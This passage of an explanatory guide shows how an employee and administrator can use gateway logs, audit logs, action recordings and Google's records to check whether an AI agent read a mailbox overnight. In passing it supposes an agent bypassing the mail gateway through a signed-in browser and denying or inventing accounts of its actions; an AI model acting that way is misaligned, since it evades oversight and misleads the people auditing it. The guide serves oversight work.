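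A browser session has no such token, so the network address matters more. SpaceXAI says that the cloud computers reach the internet from a fixed set of addresses shared by all Grok Bot customers, and that a company can get the list from its account team. If Google logged a visit to Alice's mailbox from one of those addresses, the visit almost certainly came from her cloud computer. Alice might still have made it herself, since users sometimes take over that computer to log in to a site. If Alice routes the bot's web traffic through her desktop, which Grok Bot allows for sites that block data centres, Google sees the bot's visits coming from the address she normally uses, so the address no longer helps to identify the bot.

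Some companies avoid part of this problem with a connector that uses a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The app's log then shows that a program acted, rather than an employee, but it may not show whose bot it was.

### Checking one night

Suppose an employee in New York wants to know whether a bot read their mail between midnight and 6 a.m. on 4 December 2026. Their company is on the Enterprise plan, sends the bot's Gmail requests through a gateway, and had set up Action Recording and the export well before that night.

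The first job is to convert the times. Cursor's audit log uses UTC, the international reference time, and other logs may too. New York is five hours behind UTC in December, so the period to search is 05:00 to 11:00. Somebody who typed in 00:00 to 06:00 would get the hours from 7 p.m. to 1 a.m. in New York. They would miss most of the night and might find a search that the employee had asked for over dinner. (On 1 November, when the clocks went back, the same "six hours" lasted seven, from 04:00 to 11:00 UTC.)

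It's also worth checking that each log was working. If the employee asked the bot about an email on the afternoon of 3 December, that request should be in the gateway log. If it isn't, a lack of overnight entries isn't evidence that the bot was inactive.

The employee and an administrator can then go through the records:

1. In the chat history, they look for a routine or a message that led to a mail search. A search with results at 2 a.m. would show that the bot read something. A blank history would make a routine unlikely but wouldn't count against a check-in.
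2. In Cursor's audit log, they look back over the previous weeks to see whether the employee had connected Gmail in any other way and whether anyone had set up a routine. This can't show that the bot read mail, but it tells them which routes to examine.
3. In the gateway log, a request that the gateway forwarded, with data coming back, proves access. An expired request proves that the bot tried and got nothing. If there is no line at all, the bot sent no mail request through the gateway.
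4. In the Action Recording entries, they look for calls to any mail tool, including Grok Bot's own Gmail connector, and then for visits to Gmail's website. A successful call shows that the tool returned something. It doesn't prove that the bot saw an email, because a search with no matches also succeeds. The exported search words and results would settle this if the company had chosen to receive them.
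5. In Google's log, they look for requests that used the gateway's or Cursor's token, and for sessions from Grok Bot's addresses. A logged read at the same moment as a gateway entry confirms that Google handled the request.

If the last three are empty and the logs were working, the bot probably didn't read the mail. This conclusion is stronger the more of the other routes to the mailbox the company has closed.

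### When the records disagree

A gateway request goes from Cursor to the gateway and then to Google, and it can stop at any point. Comparing the logs in that order often shows where it stopped.

If Cursor's own review asks the user to approve a request and nobody answers, Action Recording should have a decision marked as timed out, while the gateway and Google have nothing. If the gateway holds the request until it expires, Cursor and the gateway should both have an entry and Google still has none. Neither case is a contradiction. For NewCore's requests, which expired after three minutes, one would expect Cursor to have logged failed calls that lasted about three minutes each. (If a gateway sends back a polite message that the request has expired, Cursor's system might count the call as a success, so the gateway's entry is the better guide to what happened.)

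The opposite mismatch is more worrying. Suppose the gateway forwarded a request and got emails back, but Cursor logged a failure. The reply may have arrived too late or been lost on its way to Cursor. A read still took place, because the emails left Google, but the model may never have received them.

Suppose instead that Google logged a read at 3:05 a.m. and the gateway has no record of it. The bot may have bypassed the gateway, but a much more common cause of activity at 3 a.m. is the employee's phone, which checks the same account for new mail all night. The token or network address in Google's log should show which of them made the read. If the log has neither, this entry can't establish that the bot read anything.

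Some mismatches come from the logs themselves. Two entries exactly five hours apart are probably one event in two time zones. Cursor may also deliver the same log entry more than once, which could make one mailbox search look like three. Anyone counting requests should first remove the duplicates, which have the same event number.

Requests also fail for reasons unrelated to approval. outages.live's *xAI* (2026) lists an incident in which Grok Bot's connectors for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive began failing at 07:15 UTC on 4 December, which was 2:15 a.m. in New York and during the night in this example. If the employee had also connected Gmail directly, a check-in at 3 a.m. might have left a failed call in Cursor's log. Google might also have an entry for it, depending on how far the request got. Records from such a night would not show that the bot doesn't access the mailbox, because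 the same call might succeed on a night without an outage.

A log entry that shows an action should count for more than the agent's denial of it. An admission is harder to judge when no log supports it. The bot may have used the browser, or it may have made the story up.

### What to ask the agent

Questions that help find records are often more useful than "Did you read my mail?" A user can ask the bot which mail tools it has, whether its browser is signed in to Gmail, and which logins the user has saved for it. The bot can look at most of this directly, and the user can check its answers in the settings. In the New York example, if the bot replied that its browser was signed in, the user would have good reason to look beyond the gateway log.

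Asking the agent for details can also help. Unlike a flat denial, an answer such as "I searched for unpaid invoices at about ten past three" gives the administrator a time and search words to look for in the records. If they match an entry, the answer helps to explain it.

Once the logs show that a request took place, the agent can suggest a reason for it. For example, it might say that it searched the mail for meetings that clashed. The administrator can compare this explanation with the search words, if the company exported them, and with the other requests in the same turn. A calendar search just before the mail search would fit the explanation, but a search for salary details would not. Even if the records fit, the explanation is still a guess.

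The administrator should save the logs before anyone questions the bot. If the bot searches Gmail to answer, it sends new requests with the same credentials, and these may look the same in Google's log as the overnight requests.
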